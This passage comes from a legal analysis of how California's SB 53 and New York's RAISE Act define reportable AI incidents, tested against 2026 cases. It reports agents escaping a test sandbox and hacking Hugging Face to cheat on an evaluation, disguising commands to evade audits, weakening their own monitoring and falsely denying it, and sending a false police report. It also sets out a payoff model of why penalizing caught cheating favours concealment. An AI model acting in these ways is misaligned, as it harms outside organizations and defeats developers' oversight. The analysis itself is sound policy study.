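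### Detecting conduct meant to go unnoticed

The 15 days begin only when a developer discovers the incident, so they do not begin while a model's deception goes undetected. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of monitoring. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins by its models missed one of the four break-ins, and its offline monitoring did not cover all internal use. If a monitor checks a random 20 percent of a model's work and detects half of the deceptions in that sample, it has a 10 percent chance of detecting any given deception.

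Detection can be slow even when the conduct involves outsiders. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* includes an Australian case in which the developer did not detect an event of 18 June 2026 until 11 August, 54 days later. Users notice many kinds of AI failure that the company misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Users are much less likely to notice a model deceiving its developer inside the company.

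Efforts to correct a model can make the problem worse. Hochberg analyzed this with a simple mathematical model of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task. Cheating costs the agent *k*, and hiding the cheating costs a further *c*. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*ₖ. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches a cheat, the average payoffs are:

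- open cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*
- concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*

Concealed cheating therefore earns more than open cheating whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ is greater than *c*. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, and both costs are 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.60. Giving up on a task that the agent cannot solve honestly earns nothing, so training favors concealment. If the agent switches entirely from open to concealed cheating on such tasks, the monitor flags two-thirds fewer cases, although the agent cheats as often as before. For concealed cheating to earn less than giving up, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 percent of it.

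Real training is more complicated than this, and Hochberg does not claim that it explains the July 2026 tampering. But in a 2025 experiment that he cites, researchers penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, the penalized model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent. OpenAI has said that, to avoid this effect, it leaves the training rewards unchanged for samples that its misalignment monitors flag. A developer that penalizes flagged samples might see fewer warnings, conclude in good faith that it had fixed the problem, and have no incident to report.

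## How New York adopted California's definition, and what still differs

New York now defines a reportable incident by California's four triggers, almost word for word. On 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that adopted them in place of the definition the legislature had passed in June 2025. An event that counts as a critical safety incident in one state should therefore count in the other. The two laws still differ on how soon a developer must report the incident, which models are covered, how large the fine can be and whether a regulator can interpret the triggers.

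Governor Hochul signed the RAISE bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would then amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York governors often sign bills on this understanding, and the follow-up law is called a "chapter amendment". The legislature introduced the RAISE amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

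In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also said the law built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. Either reason could justify dropping New York's test of increased risk, although neither remark was specifically about incidents.

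The original act was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment postponed this to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. On a literal reading, New York's broader definition therefore seems to have been in force for about a week.

### The two definitions side by side

The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with New York's codified section 1420, as the New York State Senate publishes it. It leaves out differences in numbering, capitalization and punctuation.

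| Provision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trigger | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | Same words |
| Catastrophic-harm trigger | Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Same words |
| Loss-of-control trigger | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Same words, followed by "or" |
| Deception trigger | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same words |
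| Catastrophic risk: amount of harm | More than "50" people, or more than $1 billion (in words and figures) | More than "fifty" people, or more than $1 billion (in words only) |
| Catastrophic risk: what the model does | Three kinds of conduct | The same three, joined by "or" |
| Catastrophic risk: exclusions | Three | The same three, joined by "or" |
| Fall in the value of equity | "Does not count" as property damage | "Shall not count" as property damage |
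| Who can be a frontier developer | A "person", which the law does not define | A "person", which the law defines without mentioning government bodies |
| Separate definition for whistleblower protection | Labor Code, section 1107 | None |

The differences within the triggers don't change what a developer has to report. California's list lacks an "or", but it begins with "any of the following", so a single trigger is enough in both states.

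New York's definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so in the rare case that a government laboratory trained a frontier model, it would probably not be a frontier developer there. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium of research institutions in the state. SB 53 has no such exemptions.

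The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, the printed Assembly version of the amendment, and the codified text both use the phrase "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" only in the deception trigger. A summary by Pozza and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, wrongly includes the phrase in the definition of catastrophic risk, so that a model that evades control creates such a risk only if it meets this condition. The phrase would also make little sense there, because it would make the definition circular. The mistake could mislead a company by making the definition look narrower for models that evade control than it is.

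Courts in California and New York may interpret the same words differently. New York's article lacks SB 53's instruction to construe the law liberally, so there is a weaker argument there that the catastrophic-harm trigger covers smaller harms. New York's findings also omit California's examples of catastrophic risk, which include loss of control, so a New York court would have slightly less reason to limit the loss-of-control trigger to disasters. Courts in either state could consider the other's decisions but would not have to follow them.

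### When the time to report starts

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours, starting either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

An example shows how far apart the deadlines can be. Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model drives a forklift in a factory. On Friday 5 March 2027, it keeps driving after a worker orders it to stop, and the forklift breaks her foot. At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, the factory sends the developer a log showing that the agent received the order.

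The developer's engineers are not sure. If the log is wrong and a faulty radio link blocked the order, this was an equipment failure and not a loss of control of the model. They rule that out at 5 p.m. on Thursday 18 March, and the company concludes that it has had a critical safety incident. The possible deadlines are:

| Starting point | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer receives the log, 8 March | Thursday 11 March, 9 a.m. | Tuesday 23 March |
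| The developer reaches its conclusion, 18 March | Sunday 21 March, 5 p.m. | Friday 2 April |

New York's deadline is probably 11 March, because the log was good evidence even though it left room for doubt. In California, the developer could argue that it only suspected an incident until 18 March and so had until 2 April to report. The attorney general might answer that the developer discovered the incident when it read the log. If the developer is right, New York's deadline would fall 22 days before California's.

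New York's statute does not specify which starting point applies when the two differ. A developer could point out that section 1428, on company registration, uses the phrase "whichever occurs earlier", while the reporting section does not. But if a developer could always wait for its own determination, the reasonable-belief wording would have no effect, so a court would probably apply the earlier deadline.

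The difference in how sure a developer must be that an incident happened may matter more than the difference in deadlines. If police can never prove that an attacker used a stolen model to injure someone, the developer might have to report the incident to New York but not to California, even though both laws cover the same kinds of incidents.

However, the developer must reasonably believe that *every* element of a trigger has occurred, including the injury, and that belief depends on how the developer interprets the trigger. A company that took "loss of control" to mean an irreversible loss could know everything about the forklift by 8 March and still believe it had nothing to report. Whether that belief was reasonable would depend on whether the company's interpretation of the law was reasonable.

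New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Pozza and colleagues state that a developer that has called the police must still report to New York's oversight office within 72 hours. New York's text is as unclear on this point as California's, but it is safer to assume that the second report is required.

A 72-hour report will often lack detail, and neither state requires the developer to amend it after learning more. But New York's shorter deadline may also benefit California, because both states ask for the same four items and a company that has written a report for New York can send it to Cal OES the same day with almost no extra work. Even if the company doesn't, New York's office may share the report with "other governmental entities", a phrase that seems broad enough to include Cal OES.

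### Models outside New York and below the threshold

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but the harm does not have to occur there. For example, if a chatbot is available to New Yorkers and an incident involving it injures somebody in Texas, the developer must report the incident to New York.

New York's condition could exclude a model that a company uses only inside its California offices. This matters most for the deception trigger, because developers are most likely to catch a model deceiving them during training and internal use. The condition is probably easy to satisfy, though, because a model is arguably operating in part in New York if a few engineers use it from an office there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no similar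 clause and may therefore apply to developers outside California.

New York also left out California's sentence encouraging developers to report incidents in foundation models below the computing threshold. The effect of this omission is limited because California's sentence addresses only frontier developers, not companies that have trained only smaller models. The sentence also contradicts the definition of "critical safety incidents". It applies the term to models that are not frontier models, but all four triggers require a frontier model, so strictly no event in a smaller model can qualify. The legislature presumably meant events that would have qualified if the model had been larger.

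Neither state can require a report about these smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticizes New York's law for this, arguing that computing thresholds ignore how much autonomy an agent has, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. The paper cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

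The amended law does not include some of the provisions Matias and Zhang describe, such as regular audits, but this objection still applies to it. They also point out that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often cannot observe incidents. Lowering New York's threshold would not solve this problem, because developers cannot report injuries they never hear about.

### Penalties for not reporting

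New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million for each violation. If a large developer failed to report three incidents, and each counted as a separate violation, it would face at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Before the amendment, New York's limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

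These fines are small for a large frontier developer, which has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a $3 million fine is less than 0.6 percent of that. The risk of bad publicity or a lawsuit may do more to encourage reporting, but it could also tempt a company to keep quiet.

New York's law slightly reduces that temptation. It gives private parties no right to sue over violations, and it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. A company can therefore report that a thief used its model to hurt someone without conceding blame. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but the law has no matching clause about responsibility. New York's clause does not prevent a court from treating the report as evidence.

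Incident reports would go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT must consider passing them to the attorney general, who set up an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act charges large developers for DIGIT's costs in proportion to their shares, which should make it easier to hire people to read the reports.

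### Whether New York's regulator could change the triggers

The biggest difference for the future is that New York has a regulator, DIGIT, with a general power to make rules. Under the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), DIGIT may adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as "post-critical safety incident information".

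Cal OES has nothing comparable. The only regulations that SB 53 mentions are those designating federal reporting rules as an alternative to the state's.

Under the first part of its power, DIGIT could probably clarify undefined terms such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques". For example, it could specify that a model is out of control when it acts against its operator's instructions and nobody stops it in time, or define when a catastrophic risk "materializes". Such rules could make more events reportable in practice, but DIGIT could defend them as interpretations of the legislature's words.

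DIGIT is much less likely to have the power to remove the requirement of death or bodily injury from the weights trigger. A regulation cannot contradict the statute that authorizes it. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could argue that the case against DIGIT would be even clearer, because the legislature repealed a definition that covered harmless thefts.

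DIGIT could use the second part of the power to get around this. It could leave the definition alone and create a separate duty to report within a week, for example, any theft of a frontier model's weights, without classifying the theft as a critical safety incident. The provision seems to allow DIGIT to require more information about safety in this way.

The weaker of two plausible objections is that the provision says DIGIT may "consider" such requirements, not that it may adopt them. An agency does not need permission to consider something, and Morrison Foerster reads the provision as a power to impose them. The stronger objection is based on the statute's examples, which are information about incidents that have already qualified, plans and protocols for sharing, and companies' published safety frameworks. A court might conclude that the legislature had modest additions like these in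 mind, not a new reporting system for near misses. DIGIT would reply that the statute introduces its examples with "including but not limited to".

Enforcing the new duty would also depend on the wording of the penalty clauses. One clause penalizes failure to report an incident, but it covers only reports required by the section on critical safety incidents. Another penalizes a large developer that fails to transmit a document required "under this article", which could well include a theft report required by regulation.

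DIGIT could more easily defend a more modest rule requiring developers to follow up each critical safety incident with its cause and the repairs they made, since the statute expressly mentions information after an incident. That would fix an important weakness in the report form without changing which incidents must be reported. New York's law also requires each large developer to describe "in detail" how it identifies and responds to incidents, while California requires only a description. DIGIT might use that wording to ask how a company searches for injuries after a theft.

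DIGIT does not appear to have proposed a rule on any of this. It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably need new legislation, because the power to add requirements covers information, not model design.

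### What New York gave up

New York lost its general way of learning about dangerous events before they did harm when it repealed its 2025 definition. Suppose a software error disables a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons for a weekend, and nobody exploits it. Under the 2025 text, this would probably have been a critical failure of controls. If the model could give serious help with such a weapon, the failure would also have been good evidence of increased risk, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it. Under the amended law, none of the four triggers applies.

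The same is true of a model that breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone, unless the harm is large enough to meet the catastrophic-harm trigger or the model has also deceived its developer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was below their state's mandatory threshold. Since New York has copied the triggers, its officials would have little reason to reach a different conclusion about a similar breach in 2027. Under the repealed definition, they could have asked what the breach showed about how dangerous the model was.

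Adopting California's definition also had advantages for New York. Developers now have one list of triggers to learn, and for most triggers they no longer have to estimate whether the chance of a disaster has risen. The casualty threshold for a catastrophe fell from at least 100 people to more than 50. The deception trigger is new, although the 2025 list would have covered some deceptions as failures of controls.

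The stated reasons for the amendment do not fully explain why the risk test had to be removed. Hochul may have wanted more specific obligations, but the deception trigger still depends on a "materially increased" risk with no baseline. Uniformity with California is also an incomplete explanation, because New York kept a deadline one-fifth as long and higher fines for repeat violations.

New York could have differed from California here too without keeping the vague test. For instance, it could have taken California's four triggers and added a fifth for any deliberate theft of a frontier model's weights. That trigger would not have required anyone to estimate a risk. DIGIT may be able to use regulation to restore some of what the state lost, but a regulation is easier to challenge in court than a statute, and a later administration could withdraw it.

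### Illinois

Illinois appears to have copied the definition too. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. A comparison of the three laws by the accounting firm KPMG gives a single description of "critical safety incident" but lists the reporting rules state by state. Its examples include access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, the materialization of a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer. They do not include loss of control, but KPMG introduces them with "such as", so the omission probably means little. Illinois's main innovation is to require independent audits, which might uncover harmless incidents that the reporting triggers leave out. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison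 of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a fixed list of triggers can also become outdated, and a legislature that updates its own list would now break the uniformity that Hochul wanted.

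## How the incidents of 2026 fared under the triggers

In 2026 AI companies disclosed dozens of incidents in which their models broke into outside systems, got around restrictions or misled people. None clearly met any of the four triggers. The main cases date from May or later, when SB 53 was in force but the RAISE Act was not.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Fortune* was covering the disclosure by 21 July. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation also pointed to an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua, *California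 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

The models were running as about 700 agents at once, according to Xinhua's account of California's later court filing, and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The attorney general also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside the test environment and misusing other organizations' resources.

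The known damage was modest. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or software packages. In a 26 August report, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. No injuries have been reported.

### Testing the triggers that require harm

The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, which almost certainly count as frontier models even though they were not on sale.

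The weights trigger does not apply because nobody was hurt. The attorney general does allege that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, which could conceivably have given them access to model weights.

The loss-of-control trigger fails for the same reason. On most definitions this was plainly a loss of control, since hundreds of agents spent more than two days attacking another company without their developer noticing. (The International AI Safety Report's definition would probably exclude it, because OpenAI regained control without extreme difficulty.)

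The catastrophic-harm trigger is harder to apply. The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. On the threshold reading, that isn't enough because the catastrophe itself must happen, and nobody has suggested that the breach cost anything close to $1 billion.

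On the any-harm reading, Hugging Face's costs might count as harm, and the question would be whether the attack had carried a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss. Arguably it had, because many companies build software with files they download from Hugging Face, and an attacker who tampered with those files could do damage far beyond the platform. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a compromised update to a Ukrainian accounting program and did damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion.

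But OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, and there is no sign that they tried to spread anything. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that does not mean a billion-dollar disaster was foreseeable. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that this trigger did not apply, even on the any-harm reading.

### What officials have said

California says the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The state does not appear to have published a legal analysis of each trigger, and its position would not bind a court.

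Three months later, on 7 December, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, called it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, including the Hugging Face breach. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that analyzed SB 53 before it passed, so her office should know the text well. The office was promoting her bill to widen the definition, which gave it a reason to emphasize the law's weaknesses. But it would have had a stronger case for the bill if it had agreed with the state that the law did not cover the breach.

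Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and its original draft, SB 1047, blames the narrowing between them. According to Pho, Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the breach, because the agents did something no user had requested and the controls meant to contain them failed. However, OpenAI could have argued that its repairs left the risk no higher than before.

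### How the deception trigger could support either view

The disagreement between the state and Bauer-Kahan's office is probably about the deception trigger, the only one that requires no harm. That trigger has five conditions, and the Hugging Face case nearly meets all of them.

The first reason to report is that some of the agents disguised commands because they expected an audit. That looks like an attempt to deceive the developer to evade its monitoring, and the exclusion for tests of deception does not cover it.

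The cheating itself may also count. If an agent steals the answers to a test and submits them as its own work, its developer will form a false belief about what the model can do. If "controls or monitoring" is read broadly to include safety tests, the agent has also subverted one of those tests.

When agents break out of a sealed environment and attack a real company, their developer has good reason to think they pose a greater catastrophic risk than it had believed. OpenAI responded by building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It would be hard for OpenAI to argue that it learned nothing about risk from the episode, although a company might make such changes to protect its reputation.

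The argument against reporting is that the deceptive and dangerous parts of the episode were mostly separate. The agents escaped by exploiting a security vulnerability, which need not involve deceiving anybody, just as a burglar can pick a lock without lying to the owner. If every successful hack counted as a "deceptive technique", the word "deceptive" would add nothing to the statute. Any tricks the agents played on Hugging Face's systems were aimed at Hugging Face, not at the agents' developer.

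That leaves the disguised commands and the cheating, neither of which seems very dangerous in itself. The disguises did not affect OpenAI's own logs. The cheating would have made the models look like better hackers than they were, so OpenAI would have overestimated the danger from them. The fifth condition probably isn't met if only the manner of the deception matters, but it probably is if everything OpenAI learned from the incident matters.

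A cautious company would therefore have reported the breach. But the state's view is defensible, and it would be hard to fine OpenAI for acting on the same interpretation as the officials who administer the law.

OpenAI had discovered the breach by 21 July at the latest, so if the breach qualified, the 15-day reporting deadline fell no later than 5 August. Telling the public would not have met this duty, because SB 53 requires a report to Cal OES.

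### Four more cases

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). OpenAI detected the breach on 11 August. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

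*The Claude intrusions.* Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

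On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

*Anthropic's business systems.* Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said in October that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

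No official appears to have ruled on any of these incidents under SB 53. The table is based on the statute's wording and the published facts, and a court or Cal OES might disagree with it.

| Case | Weights | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | No, because nobody was injured | No, because a breach of aggregate statistics is very unlikely to cost $1 billion | No, because nobody was injured | No, because nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI |
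| Claude intrusions | No, because nobody was injured | No on the threshold reading; arguable for the malicious package on the any-harm reading | No, because nobody was injured | No, because Anthropic found no concealment |
| Weakened monitoring | No, because nobody was injured | No, because there is no report of harm | No, because nobody was injured | Possible for the agent that lied; unlikely for the other |
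| Anthropic's business systems | No, because the intruders reached no weights and injured nobody | No, because the damage and the apparent risk were far too small | No, because nobody was injured | No, because outsiders broke in and no model deceived its own developer |

The weakened monitoring is the closest case. An agent that turns down its developer's monitoring because it mistakenly thinks it has permission isn't being deceptive. But the agent that denied turning down the monitoring gave false information to the people or systems checking on it, and it did so outside any test designed to elicit a lie.

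OpenAI could still object that the agent lied after it had weakened the monitoring, so the lie was not the means of subverting it. This objection is fairly weak, because a false denial can keep monitoring weak for longer by delaying the repair. A better objection is that the lie may not have demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. That depends on what the model could have done while OpenAI was watching it less closely, and so on its skills and its access to other systems. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the lie, which makes an innocent cause harder to rule out but also gives the company less reason to trust the model elsewhere.

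The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems was the least dangerous of the four incidents. Most importantly, the intruders had not reached the model weights. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to find that out or to tell the state.

Smaller incidents raise similar issues. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The model deceived the police, not Anthropic, so the deception trigger did not apply. If officers had acted on the report and injured a suspect, the loss-of-control trigger might have applied. The duty to report the incident would then have depended on what the police did next, even though sending the false tip was equally dangerous either way.

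### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

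Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

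It is difficult to know how serious the other incidents were, because a "loss of control" in the complaint could be anything from an agent opening a website it was not supposed to visit to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Bonta says he could not find out either. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some incidents only in general terms.

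OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. The spokesperson also said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI.

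The suit relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. Neither requires the kind of injury that SB 53's triggers require. Neither the complaint's caption nor its introduction mentions SB 53, and Smalley and Xinhua describe no claim based on it.

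SB 53 might still play a role. California courts let plaintiffs use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes, so Bonta could argue that a violation of SB 53 was also unfair competition. His allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies resembles a claim under SB 53's rule that large developers must comply with their published frameworks. An argument based on incident reporting would be much harder, since the state's position is that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

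The two laws also punish violations differently. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single unreported incident. But courts can count violations in other ways. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing after counting the company's misleading communications individually. Bonta also wants OpenAI to pay back any money it obtained improperly, and he wants court orders to stop the practices and abate the alleged nuisance. SB 53's penalties for unreported incidents don't include these remedies.

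Four advocacy groups filed a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite reports that the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. SB 53 would not have let the groups sue for penalties.

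In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). This is the most specific public accusation that OpenAI broke the law in 2026, but it concerns a duty other than incident reporting. A large developer can break that duty without any incident having occurred.

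### Whether anyone has filed a report

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report with Cal OES. This is weak evidence that none has, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. A company could also have filed one as a precaution without announcing it.

Still, there are reasons to expect a very low number. Hardly any of the known incidents give a company a reason to file. The state considers even the Hugging Face breach below the threshold, and Bauer-Kahan's office writes that companies voluntarily reported much of what people know about recent losses of control. Bonta's difficulty in learning about these incidents would also be harder to explain if Cal OES had received detailed reports on them, because Cal OES is allowed to share reports with other state agencies.

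### What voluntary disclosure revealed

Under the state's reading of the threshold, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but the company told the public about it anyway. Its account was fuller than a report to Cal OES would have been. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff explained that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. The company also described its repairs, which SB 53 does not require in a report.

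In August, OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed a danger that had not yet led to an incident. It announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, and that it had paused some internal work on the model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report this to the attorney general, but the legislature deleted that trigger.

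Because these disclosures were public, other companies could learn from them. A week after Anthropic announced its first intrusions, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company during testing. The same contractor, Irregular, had run Meta's test. ABC News reported that, according to an Irregular spokesperson, the episode involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta would not have learned of the problem from a confidential report to Cal OES unless the state had passed the warning on.

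But the companies chose what to disclose and when. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach. If that breach had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to tell Cal OES by 26 August, 15 days after detecting it. The law would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

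Outsiders also found incidents that the companies had missed or had not published. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the July attack. In September, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI said the same day that its agents had used several other government websites in unexpected ways, but that it had found no evidence of a compromise.

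The lawsuit may make companies less willing to volunteer such information, because prosecutors and private plaintiffs can use published failures against them. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out suggests that it sees this risk. Bonta could reasonably answer that he is suing over unsafe testing and misleading assurances, and that OpenAI withheld most of the incidents anyway. But a company deciding whether to disclose a harmless break-in will probably notice that SB 53 does not require it to tell the state, and that telling the public could help somebody sue.

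## Proposals to widen the definition, August to December 2026

By the end of September 2026, after that summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Governor Newsom both wanted SB 53 strengthened. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, and Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. The most concrete proposal came on 7 December, when Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the ASSURE Act. It would give developers one day to report some losses of control that hurt nobody.

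### OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should go beyond reporting. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and testing to catch serious problems such as hacking or the reading of confidential data. It also wanted stricter security rules throughout development.

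This request would not by itself change the definition of a critical safety incident. On the state's reading of SB 53, a developer whose monitors caught its agents hacking another company would still not have to report it. But monitoring addresses a separate weakness of the law. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a wider definition achieves little if the developer doesn't notice what its models are doing. OpenAI apparently learned of the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face.

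OpenAI acknowledged that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work", delayed its research and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told *Fortune* that competitors might lack the systems and money to meet similar demands. The request could therefore help OpenAI keep its lead.

The strength of this objection depends on who would have to do the monitoring. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can probably afford it, but a start-up that has just crossed the computing threshold might struggle. The objection is much weaker against a wider reporting duty, because SB 53's report has only four short items. California could widen the definition for every frontier developer and require monitoring only from the bigger ones.

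### The executive order and the November report

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. They were to advise on requiring companies to also report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). Newsom also wanted advice on outside evaluations, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and an emergency "kill switch". Some of these ideas had been in SB 1047.

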